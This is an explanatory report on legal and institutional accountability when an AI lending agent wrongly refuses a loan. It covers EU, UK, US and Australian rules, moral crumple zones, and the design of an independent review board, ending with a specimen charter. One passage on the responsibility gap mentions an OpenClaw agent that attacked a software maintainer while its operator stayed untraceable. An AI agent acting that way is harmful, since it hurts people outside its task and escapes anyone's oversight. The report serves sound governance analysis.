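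Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

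The tribunal reached this decision without finding out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and this chatbot only supplied information. Still, the reasoning seems to apply at least as well to an agent that refuses loans, because the lender chose to give it that task. The loan applicant would need a different legal claim, though, since Moffatt won by showing that he had relied on a false statement.

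### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more serious argument along these lines in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully do either, so perhaps nobody is responsible for some of what it does. Today's agents partly fit this description. Nobody at the invented lender could have predicted this particular refusal, and even the replay produced different decisions from the same input.

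The technology ethicist Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to share out responsibility when they design and adopt a technology. A lender can expect its agent to refuse some applicants wrongly, even if it does not know which ones. It can test the agent, limit the agent's powers or keep using staff instead. Deploying the agent is therefore a choice that the lender can explain and justify to a forum, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

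This reply works well for answerability and compensation. The law already makes employers pay for some wrongs by their employees, even when the employer did nothing wrong. The reply is weaker on moral blame. If the lender had tested its agent thoroughly and an error that nobody could have foreseen still occurred, it might owe the applicant a remedy without deserving blame. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly separates culpability from moral and public accountability. The reply also depends on someone being able to identify the deployer. When an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer, nobody could find its operator, so the operator could not be made to answer in practice, even if it was responsible in principle.

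### EU data protection law and two court rulings

In the EU, the applicant's main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 also gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22.

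In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered who is responsible when one company scores a person and another acts on the score. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA explained its scoring in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, the scoring company owes the applicant an explanation. Otherwise, the applicant might get none, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank would not have the information.

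In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough. An adequate explanation might show how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see.

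The lender could produce such an explanation by replaying the decision. The earlier tests changed the model, the prompt and the policy, so the lender would need further runs that changed the applicant's income instead. These might show that the agent usually approved the same application with an income of €35,000. The lender would probably also have to disclose that the agent used version 6 of the policy, since that was part of the procedure it applied.

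### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amendment available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved their start for credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They include the following:

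- *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
- *Article 19* requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- *Article 26*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

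Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control, so the lender would not have to keep the provider's records of the model upgrade.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must identify the people who verify the results, but Article 12 does not list the model version, the prompt or the retrieved documents for any system. The missing name at step 6 of the loan refusal might therefore not breach Article 12, even after December 2027, but it would make compliance with Article 26 harder to prove. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* argues that a deployer needs to show who the reviewer was and what they had authority to decide, and that an organisation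 chart is not evidence of oversight.

The lender may have a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. The Act treats a company as a provider if it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, so a lender that built its agent around a rented model would probably count as the agent's provider. From December 2027, Article 25 will require the lender and the suppliers of its model and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the lender needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty. A small lender would then have a legal basis to request records that a large model provider might otherwise refuse to promise.

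### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

*Article 86* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also applies to decisions that are not fully automated, so it could cover a letter that an employee had approved. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must be good enough for consumers to challenge the decision effectively.

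It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk begin only on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A lender could argue that no credit system is high-risk until then. The applicant could reply that the Act's list of high-risk uses already includes credit assessment, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted it to start later.

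Systems already in use may be exempt from most of the Act for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that a company put into service before 2 December 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Separate rules cover banned practices and systems that public authorities use. The invented lender's agent could therefore remain exempt for years, and the parties might disagree about whether a model upgrade was a significant design change.

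Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on automated decisions, argues that the Article 86 right remains secondary to its equivalent in the GDPR.

Borrowers have a more practical right under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request an explanation, respond to it and have the decision reviewed with human involvement. The lender could not avoid this right by having an employee approve the letter, because the assessment only has to "involve" automation. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

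### Product liability

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. It also covers defects from software updates while the manufacturer controls the product, so a provider could be liable for a faulty model upgrade.

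The directive makes it easier to sue a company that has most of the evidence. If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions.

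None of this helps the loan applicant, because the directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the person did not use professionally. It could, for example, help someone whose family photographs an agent had deleted.

National parliaments also have to pass laws to put the directive into effect. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

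The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gap this left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that renewed calls for such rules have divided the centrist parties in the European Parliament. For now, an applicant who lost money through a wrongful refusal would have to use national contract or negligence law, or Article 82 of the GDPR, which provides compensation for damage from a breach of data protection rules.

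### Applying the EU rules to the loan refusal

The applicant's rights depend heavily on the date. The table assumes a consumer loan within the limits of the Consumer Credit Directive.

| Rule | Refusal on 14 May 2026 | Refusal on 10 December 2026 | Refusal after 2 December 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Does not apply | Applies through national law | Applies through national law |
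| AI Act, Article 86 | Does not apply | Unclear | Applies to new or significantly changed systems |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Do not apply | Do not apply | Apply to new or significantly changed systems |
| New Product Liability Directive | Does not apply | Does not cover a refused loan | Does not cover a refused loan |

If the refusal happened on 14 May 2026, the applicant would rely mainly on the GDPR, and the lender would have to answer. The lender decided why and how to use the applicant's data, so it is the controller, which has most of the duties under the GDPR. The model provider probably handled the data on the lender's instructions. If so, it is a processor, which has to help the lender respond to the applicant but does not have to give the applicant an explanation itself.

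The data bureau is the controller of its own records, so the applicant can ask it to correct the €31,000 figure. *SCHUFA* probably does not make the bureau responsible for explaining the refusal, because the bureau supplied the applicant's income, not a prediction about repayment. If it had supplied a credit score that largely determined the decision, the applicant could have requested an explanation from the bureau too.

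Article 22 applies only if the decision was solely automated, which depends on step 6. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The approver saw only the letter, so the refusal was probably, legally, solely automated. The lender would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22. If it relied on the contract exception, it would have to offer the applicant a review by someone who could see the whole file and reverse the refusal.

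### Rules outside the EU

Other countries also place most duties on the lender, but differ on when the applicant can demand human review.

| Place | Main rule for a refused loan | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Lenders may automate most decisions if they offer safeguards, including human intervention | In force |
| US (federal) | The lender must give specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to request them | In force |
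| California | People get notice, access to information and, in many cases, an opt-out or a human appeal | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | A 2024 law on high-risk AI would require explanations and a chance to appeal | Postponed in 2025 to 30 June 2026, with a narrower replacement later under discussion |
| Australia | A parliamentary committee wants the law to hold people and companies accountable for their agents | Recommendation only |

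The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition in Article 22 of the UK GDPR with permission to automate significant decisions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. If a lender makes such a decision without meaningful human involvement, it must tell the applicant about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. *Human review*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends that reviewers have the authority and independence to challenge decisions, and that the organisation record when and why they override the AI.

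In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's rules on refusals apply whether or not the lender used AI. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau and state that the bureau did not make the decision. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors with the bureau. This gives each company a duty it can carry out, since the lender knows its reasons and the bureau can check its data.

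California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The approval at step 6 would also fail this test. But California's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so many bank loans may fall outside the rules. Colorado's law has been revised repeatedly, so anyone relying on it should check the current text.

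The Australian proposal is recommendation 22 of a report that the Parliamentary Joint Select Committee on AI tabled on 24 November 2026. As Neely summarises it, when people or companies would otherwise be responsible for a task, the law must be able to hold them accountable if an agent carries it out. The proposal would rule out the argument that the tribunal rejected in *Moffatt*, but Neely's summary does not cover how to divide responsibility between a deployer and its suppliers.

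### Blaming the person who approved the letter

The employee at step 6 is the easiest person to blame for the loan refusal, because approving the letter was the last human act before it went out. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. A person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for what it does, which protects the system and the companies behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

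In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone, but also that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and supervised its drivers inadequately. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

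The loan approver had less control than Vasquez, who could have braked. The approver could have rejected the letter, but nothing in it showed that the policy was out of date. It would be fairer to blame an approver who had the full file, knew that version 7 was in force and approved the refusal without checking. Even then, the lender should consider whether the approver had enough time, since the ICO expects reviewers to have manageable caseloads as well as training.

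A lender has an incentive to describe the approval in two incompatible ways. It would want to show that the approver made a real decision, so that Article 22 does not apply. But it would have to admit that the approver saw only the letter if it wanted to defend them or explain why they missed the error. The same evidence should settle both whether the refusal was a human decision and whether the approver was at fault. If the approver had too little information to make it a human decision, the lender cannot reasonably blame them for failing to correct it.

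In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. Green also argued that the policies can let agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability. Adding only the approver's name to the invented lender's log could have a similar effect, because it would identify an employee to blame without showing how little that person could check.

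## Setting up an independent review board

The applicant in the invented loan case can ask the lender for an explanation and, in some circumstances, a human review. But the lender would choose the reviewer, pay them and control which records they saw. An independent review board takes those choices away from the lender. It adds to the applicant's existing options, which include the courts, the data protection authority and often a public ombudsman. The founder first has to decide the board's purpose, which determines how much power, money and access it needs.

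### Advising, investigating or deciding

A board can advise a company on its plans, investigate what went wrong, or rule on a dispute. Of the three, companies accept advice most readily because they still make the final decision, but this also means they can ignore it. Advice can also come before an agent goes live, early enough to prevent harm.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes two advisory boards that collapsed. One was Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced in 2019 with eight members who were to meet four times a year. Employees petitioned Google to remove controversial appointees, another member resigned in protest, and Google closed the council about a week after announcing it. *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review* (Drukarch and Viktorova) attributes the failure to the opaque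 selection of members and the council's lack of clear authority. The council closed before it could do any work, so its failure is better evidence of problems with selection than with authority.

The ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser weapons, lasted three years. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. The board had recently advised against even a limited trial of such drones with police. Axon paused the project amid the public criticism, so the members had some influence, but by resigning they gave up their means of applying such pressure again.

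A review board that only gives advice works better when someone else has the power to decide. In *AI Ethical Review Committees and the Future of Responsible AI*, Hunar proposes advisory committees for international arbitration, where private arbitrators settle a dispute instead of a court. Arbitrators who had used AI could send a draft ruling to a committee of lawyers, computer scientists and privacy specialists, and get a written opinion within 7 to 14 days. If a party later challenged the ruling in court, a different panel could advise the judges. The committees could not change a ruling, and they would depend on arbitrators disclosing their use of AI, which most arbitration rules do not require.

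A board that reviews the hypothetical lender's disputed refusals needs the power to rule on them, as arbitrators and courts do in arbitration. If the board could only advise, the lender would be judging its own case.

### Why accident investigators do not assign blame

A board has to find out what happened before it can rule on a dispute. Aviation gives the investigation and the ruling to different bodies. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), the only purpose of an air safety investigation is to prevent future accidents, and identifying a cause does not imply that anyone was at fault. The investigators take no instructions from anyone. They are independent of both airlines and aviation regulators, since a regulator's own decisions may have contributed to an accident.

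According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), information from major air accident investigations may not be used to punish individuals or sue organisations. EU law does let courts or other authorities order disclosure in some circumstances. The protection encourages people to be honest. The employee who approved the refusal letter might admit to investigators that they approved dozens of letters an hour without reading them. The lender needs to know this, but the employee is unlikely to say it if they could be fired for it.

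Looking for blame can also end an inquiry too early, because once a board has found a party liable, it may have no reason to ask why the approval screen showed only the letter. *Beyond Training* adds that incident reports tend to be suppressed or politicised when the same organisations operate a system, regulate it and investigate its failures.

Separation also has drawbacks. An investigation that only recommends improvements would not get the applicant's loan reconsidered. Two bodies would have to collect the same logs, and a panel that never saw the investigators' findings might get the cause wrong.

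The lender could reduce these costs by separating the evidence instead of duplicating all the work. The investigators and the panel would both receive the logs, the policy versions and any replay results, but only the investigators would receive voluntary statements from staff. The panel would decide what the lender owed the applicant and make no findings about individual employees. A private charter cannot stop a court or regulator from demanding the statements, so the lender should explain this to staff and promise not to discipline anyone based on what they tell the investigators.

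The investigations do not have to be large. *Robot Accident Investigation* notes that airlines and hospitals conduct hundreds or thousands of their own each year, often within days or weeks.

### Four bodies that already rule on disputes

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Bodies certified under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act handle similar disputes with many online platforms. In the US, independent review organisations reconsider health insurers' refusals to pay for treatment, mainly when the refusal depended on a medical judgement. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints against lenders, insurers and other financial firms under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

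| Body | Who chooses the decision-makers | Who pays | Who may bring a case | Effect of a ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight Board | The board selects members, and trustees chosen by Meta appoint them | Meta, through a trust | Users who have already appealed to Meta, and Meta itself | Binds Meta on the post in dispute |
| Article 21 bodies | Each body, after a national regulator certifies it | Platforms and sometimes users, through fees | Users whose posts or accounts a platform restricted, and people who reported illegal content | Not binding |
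| US independent review organisations | Each accredited organisation, after a state or health plan assigns it the case | Usually the insurer or health plan | Patients, usually after an internal appeal | Binds the insurer |
| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Directors appointed by the financial regulator | Financial firms, through levies and case fees | Consumers and small businesses that have already complained to the firm | Binds the firm if the customer accepts it |

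The first two regularly review decisions made by AI. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* describes moderation decisions as increasingly automated. The health reviewers and the ombudsman may also receive cases in which software made or influenced the decision, but they are included here mainly as examples of how to organise a board.

All four mostly judge whether the outcome was right or fair, and none exists specifically to trace an agent's actions. Accident investigators do closer work. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated crashes involving Tesla's semi-automated cars and Uber's self-driving test car, but it does not award compensation to victims.

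### Inside the company, outside it, or both

An internal board finds information more easily because its members know the company's staff and systems. But senior managers can disband it, and its members may fear for their jobs if they oppose a profitable project. An external board is more independent, and a contract can oblige the company to follow its rulings. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to give up this much control. They also point out that an external board may take longer to get information and understand how the company works.

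A two-tier arrangement combines internal and external review. The refusal first goes to an employee of the lender who has the full file and the authority to reverse it, and the applicant can then go to an external board. The lender can correct obvious errors quickly, such as the use of a superseded policy, and the board can concentrate on cases still in dispute. The first tier needs a deadline, or the lender could keep applicants away from the board by not finishing its review.

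Schuett and colleagues also suggest that one external board could serve several companies. This would suit small lenders, which might have only a few disputes a year. A shared board would build expertise faster and depend less on any one lender's money.

### Who may bring a case

The Oversight Board accepts cases from people who posted or reported content, and from Meta. Its bylaws require users to have an active account and to apply within 15 days of Meta's final decision (Oversight Board, 2025). The board then chooses which cases to hear, favouring those that could guide future decisions.

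Neither rule would suit a lender. A board that reviewed only the most instructive refusals would leave most applicants without a ruling. The 15-day limit would exclude an applicant who learned months later that the data bureau's income figure was wrong. The account requirement would be a problem for other kinds of agent, which can harm people who have never been customers of the company using them.

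The lender's board should hear every eligible complaint from an applicant or their representative. The lender should be able to refer difficult cases, and so should any employee it blames for an agent's decision. A consumer organisation might be allowed to bring a group of similar refusals, because individual applicants often cannot see a pattern across cases. Accepting cases from more people will increase the board's workload, but it can review complaints about the same outdated policy together.

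### Choosing, paying and removing members

A company can appoint the first members quickly, but people may then see them as its representatives. Letting members choose their own successors reduces the company's influence, although they may keep choosing people like themselves. Having an outside committee choose the members avoids both problems if the company can find respected organisations willing to serve on it.

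Meta used a mixture of these methods. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Meta selected the first co-chairs and then chose the other members jointly with them. The board now selects candidates, and trustees formally appoint them, but Meta chooses the trustees. US health plans that arrange their own external reviews under the federal rules must contract with at least three accredited organisations and rotate cases among them, so a plan cannot send every case to the most sympathetic one.

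A review board's size depends on its workload. The Oversight Board can have 11 to 40 members and had 20 in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). Panels of five hear its standard cases. The lender could start with six members and panels of three. Its board would need people who understand credit law, people who can assess technical evidence, and people who have advised borrowers and might notice, for example, that an income figure left out a second job.

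A member whose reappointment depends on the company may hesitate to rule against it. Oversight Board members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. Under the bylaws, renewal is automatic for members who have fulfilled their contracts, which reduces the pressure. A single, longer term would remove it, but experienced members would leave sooner. Very short terms are riskier. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of that board, criticise the one-year terms of the trustees who help oversee Anthropic, an AI company. They recommend fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause.

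Removing a board member should require both a serious reason and a large majority. The Oversight Board can vote by a two-thirds majority to request a member's removal, but only for breaking its code of conduct, and the trustees have to agree. The trustees can also remove a member on their own, but nobody may remove a member because of a ruling.

Unpaid service suits only light duties. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Members of the Oversight Board, who work part-time, reportedly earn six-figure sums. The most important safeguard for independence is that pay does not depend on the result. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) recommends evaluating human overseers on how diligently they worked, not on what they decided, and the same principle makes sense for a board.

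The Oversight Board disqualifies people who work for Meta or are suing it, and requires members to disclose large shareholdings in the company. The lender's rules would also have to cover its suppliers, because a member who advised the model provider could favour it by blaming the retriever. Since most agents rely on models from a few companies, the lender may struggle to find engineers with no ties to any of them. Engineers with such ties could still serve if they disclosed them and stepped aside from affected cases.

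### Money the company cannot take back

According to Lawfare, Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into a trust in the Oversight Board's early years to fund the board for six years, or about $22 million a year. The payments are irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, but it can pay less in future.

In 2024 Meta promised the Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta had cut funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. In May 2026 the board announced extra money to keep it running through 2028. The amount was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another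 13 million US dollars*, which is less than half the yearly minimum Meta promised in 2024.

An irrevocable trust therefore protects a board only until the money runs out. The lender could commit to keeping at least two years of the board's costs in the trust and to giving two years' notice before withdrawing. It should also pay for the board to finish any cases still open when it withdraws.

Other ways of funding a board create different incentives. The UK ombudsman's levies spread the cost over many firms, so no single firm can threaten its budget, but a levy needs a law or an industry-wide agreement. Per-case fees match income to workload but reward a board for attracting complaints. The European Commission explains that under Article 21, the platform pays all the fees if the user wins. Users also choose which body to approach, so a body might attract more business by ruling for them, which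 is one reason certification matters. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, states in its guidance *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* that the bodies must be financially independent of both platforms and users.

### Engineers and records

The board needs at least one engineer of its own who can check whether anyone has altered the log, find out which versions were running and repeat the replay. Without one, it would have to rely on the lender's engineers to interpret the evidence against the lender. The board can hire outside specialists for cases that raise unusual questions, such as whether fine-tuning caused an error.

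The board also needs the right to see records. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points to the NTSB, which has full access to flight logs and maintenance records after an accident and can interview staff. The UK ombudsman can require firms to provide documents, and a court can treat an unjustified refusal as contempt.

The Oversight Board has weaker rights. Meta must give it basic information about each case, but can refuse further requests for reasons including technical difficulty, legal or privacy concerns, and Meta's own view that the board does not reasonably need the information. Meta also maintains the software through which members receive their case files. If the invented lender could refuse requests for similar reasons, it could decide that its board did not need to know which policy the agent had retrieved.

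The charter should therefore list the records the lender must always provide, including the model version, the system prompt, the full context, the policy documents, the checking component's log and the approver's identity. The board should also be able to test a copy of the agent without sending letters to anyone. If the lender withholds something without a legal reason, the board should be able to draw conclusions against the lender. The charter does not bind suppliers, so the lender has to secure their records by contract.

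Even with broad access, not every member should see everything. The Global Privacy Assembly wants overseers to have all the information relevant to a decision but no unnecessary personal data. The engineer could remove other applicants' names before passing the logs to the panel.

### Rulings and publication

Binding rulings give applicants more certainty, while advisory ones are easier for a company to accept. Article 21 falls between the two, since platforms must deal with the bodies in good faith but need not follow their decisions. The UK ombudsman's rulings bind the firm only if the customer accepts them, and a customer who rejects a ruling can still go to court. The ombudsman's approach is a good model for the lender, because the lender chose to use an agent and has far more resources than the applicant.

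A private board gets its power from a contract. Schuett and colleagues note that the board cannot force a company to comply, and that the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breaking the contract. Applicants have not signed the lender's contract with the board, so the lender should also promise them directly, in its application terms, that it will follow the board's rulings.

The board could order the lender to have someone with authority to approve the loan decide again, using the current policy and a verified income figure. It could also award compensation for losses caused by the wrongful refusal. It should not be able to order the lender to grant a loan, because EU law requires lenders to assess whether a consumer can repay, and a panel reviewing an agent's mistake may not have done that assessment.

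Broader proposals, such as changing the approval screen, can remain advisory because they affect the lender's budget and other customers. Meta similarly has to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts within about seven days, unless doing so could break the law, but only has to respond publicly to the board's recommendations within 60 days.

Published rulings let other applicants see how the board treated similar cases, and let outsiders judge its reasoning. The lender should have a few days to check a ruling for personal data but no power to change its substance. Meta has about three days to do this for Oversight Board rulings. The Oversight Board does not name the members who heard each case, partly for their safety. The lender's board has less reason for secrecy, and naming the panel members would help people spot conflicts of interest.

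### Objections to company-funded boards

A board that deals with the same company year after year may adopt the company's view of what is reasonable. Outside appointments, single terms and fixed pay reduce this risk of capture but cannot eliminate it. The board's independence also depends on how easily the company can change the rules. Meta can amend the bylaws on who may bring a case if it consults the Oversight Board and gets the trustees' consent, which they may not unreasonably withhold. The lender's charter should require the board's agreement to any change.

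Another objection is that a board makes a company's power look more legitimate than it is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that court-like bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board can help legitimate how a platform moderates speech, but not the amount of control a private company has over it. One example came in 2025, when Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without the board's input. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of campaigners asked the whole board to resign.

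Yoshino and Lemos accept that the board is far from perfect and that company oversight cannot replace legislation. If its members had resigned, users would also have lost the chance to get a binding ruling on an individual post. Abiri's objection is still a good reason to limit what a board claims to do. The lender's board could decide whether the agent treated an applicant properly, but its existence would not show that the lender should be using an agent to assess loans. If the board concludes that the lender should stop using one, it should be free to say so publicly.

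Cost is a serious problem for small disputes. Suppose three members each spend two days on a refusal and an engineer spends three, at €800 a day each. The case would cost €7,200, which could exceed the lender's profit on the loan. Most cases should therefore end at the first tier, and a single member could decide those with clear records. If the outdated policy affected 300 applicants, the board could establish the cause once and apply the finding to each file. Where a public ombudsman already handles loan complaints well, the lender might do better to share its records with the ombudsman and pay for technical help than to create a new board.

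Boards can also be slow. The Oversight Board may take 90 days to select a standard case and aims to decide it within another 90. Someone who needs a loan to replace a car cannot wait six months. US federal rules give independent review organisations 45 days for most cases and 72 hours for urgent ones, so faster review is possible. The lender could also offer a fresh decision by a qualified employee within a few days, without waiting for the board to establish why the agent refused the loan.

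### A specimen charter

This charter is for the invented lender. The numbers are starting points, and a lawyer would need to adapt the text to national law.

**Charter of the Lending Decisions Review Board**

1. **Purpose.** The board rules on disputes about loan decisions that the lender's AI agent made or influenced. Using the board does not affect anyone's right to go to a court, regulator or ombudsman.
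2. **Access.** Applicants may bring a case free of charge once the lender has reviewed its decision, or after 30 days if it has not. They have 12 months from learning of the problem. The lender, and any employee it blames for the decision, may also refer a case.
3. **Members.** The board has six members, with expertise in credit law, software and advice to borrowers. A committee of three outside organisations appoints them. The lender has no vote.
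4. **Terms.** Members serve one five-year term, except that the first members serve three, four or five years. Four of the other five members may remove someone for misconduct, incapacity or an undisclosed conflict, but never for a ruling.
5. **Pay and conflicts.** Pay does not depend on outcomes. Members disclose ties to the lender and its suppliers, and step aside from affected cases.
6. **Funding.** The lender keeps two years' costs in an irrevocable trust. It gives two years' notice before ending its support and pays for the board to finish open cases.
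7. **Staff and records.** The board hires its own engineer. Within ten working days of a request, the lender provides the complete record and a test copy of the agent. It may withhold only what the law forbids it to disclose or what legal privilege protects. The board may draw conclusions from any other refusal.
8. **Investigations.** A separate team investigates how to prevent similar errors. It does not give staff statements to the panel, and the panel makes no findings of individual fault.
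9. **Rulings.** Panels of three follow the board's published procedure and standard of proof. One member may decide a case if the records are clear. If the applicant accepts a ruling, it binds the lender, which complies within 14 days unless the law prevents it. The board may order a new decision, a correction or compensation.
10. **Publication.** The board publishes its rulings with reasons and without applicants' names. The lender responds publicly to recommendations within 60 days.
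11. **Amendments.** Changes need the agreement of the lender and four members, and do not affect cases already under way.

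## Hearing and deciding a disputed case

The charter gives the loan applicant in the invented case somewhere to complain, but the board still has to write its procedure and choose its standard of proof. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five ways in which a challenge to an automated decision can fail:

- *Opacity.* The person does not know why the organisation made the decision.
- *Explanation without evidence.* The person gets a reason but cannot check it.
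- *Evidence without a forum.* The person has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- *A forum without standards.* Reviewers can decide however they like.
- *Standards without remedies.* The person wins and nothing changes. For example, a credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record as it was.

Stewart argues that most research and regulation deals only with opacity. A refusal letter that cites low income gives the applicant a reason but no way to check the income figure or the policy behind it.

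### Opening a case

The board's staff first check whether the case is admissible under the charter. Applicants should not have to identify the fault, because the lender has the records needed to find it.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes the evidence needed to open a review (the triggering standard) from the evidence needed to reverse the decision (the overturn standard). The triggering standard requires only a serious possibility of error. Suppose the lender's website gives the minimum income under version 7 of its policy, and the applicant's €31,000 is above it. A copy of that page and the refusal letter should be enough to open a review, but not to overturn the refusal, because the lender might have had another reason for it, such as the applicant's debts.

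Some decisions cause further harm while the board is reviewing them. One member should be able to suspend a decision within a few days if there is a serious possibility of error, the harm would be hard to undo, and suspension would not cause greater harm to someone else. This works well when an agent has closed an account or scheduled files for deletion. Suspending a loan refusal does not give the applicant a loan, but the member could order the lender to reopen the file and hold the interest rate it had quoted.

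The staff should also send the lender a preservation notice on the day the complaint arrives. The lender then forwards it to the model provider, the data bureau and any other supplier. In the notice, the staff should ask the provider to keep both model versions available.

### Disclosure and Stewart's 168 cases

Next, the lender must disclose its records. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a UK research project on AI in criminal justice, recommends disclosing a system's error reports, maintenance and update records, transaction logs and any remote access. The lender's error reports might include earlier complaints about the superseded policy, which would show that staff already knew of the problem.

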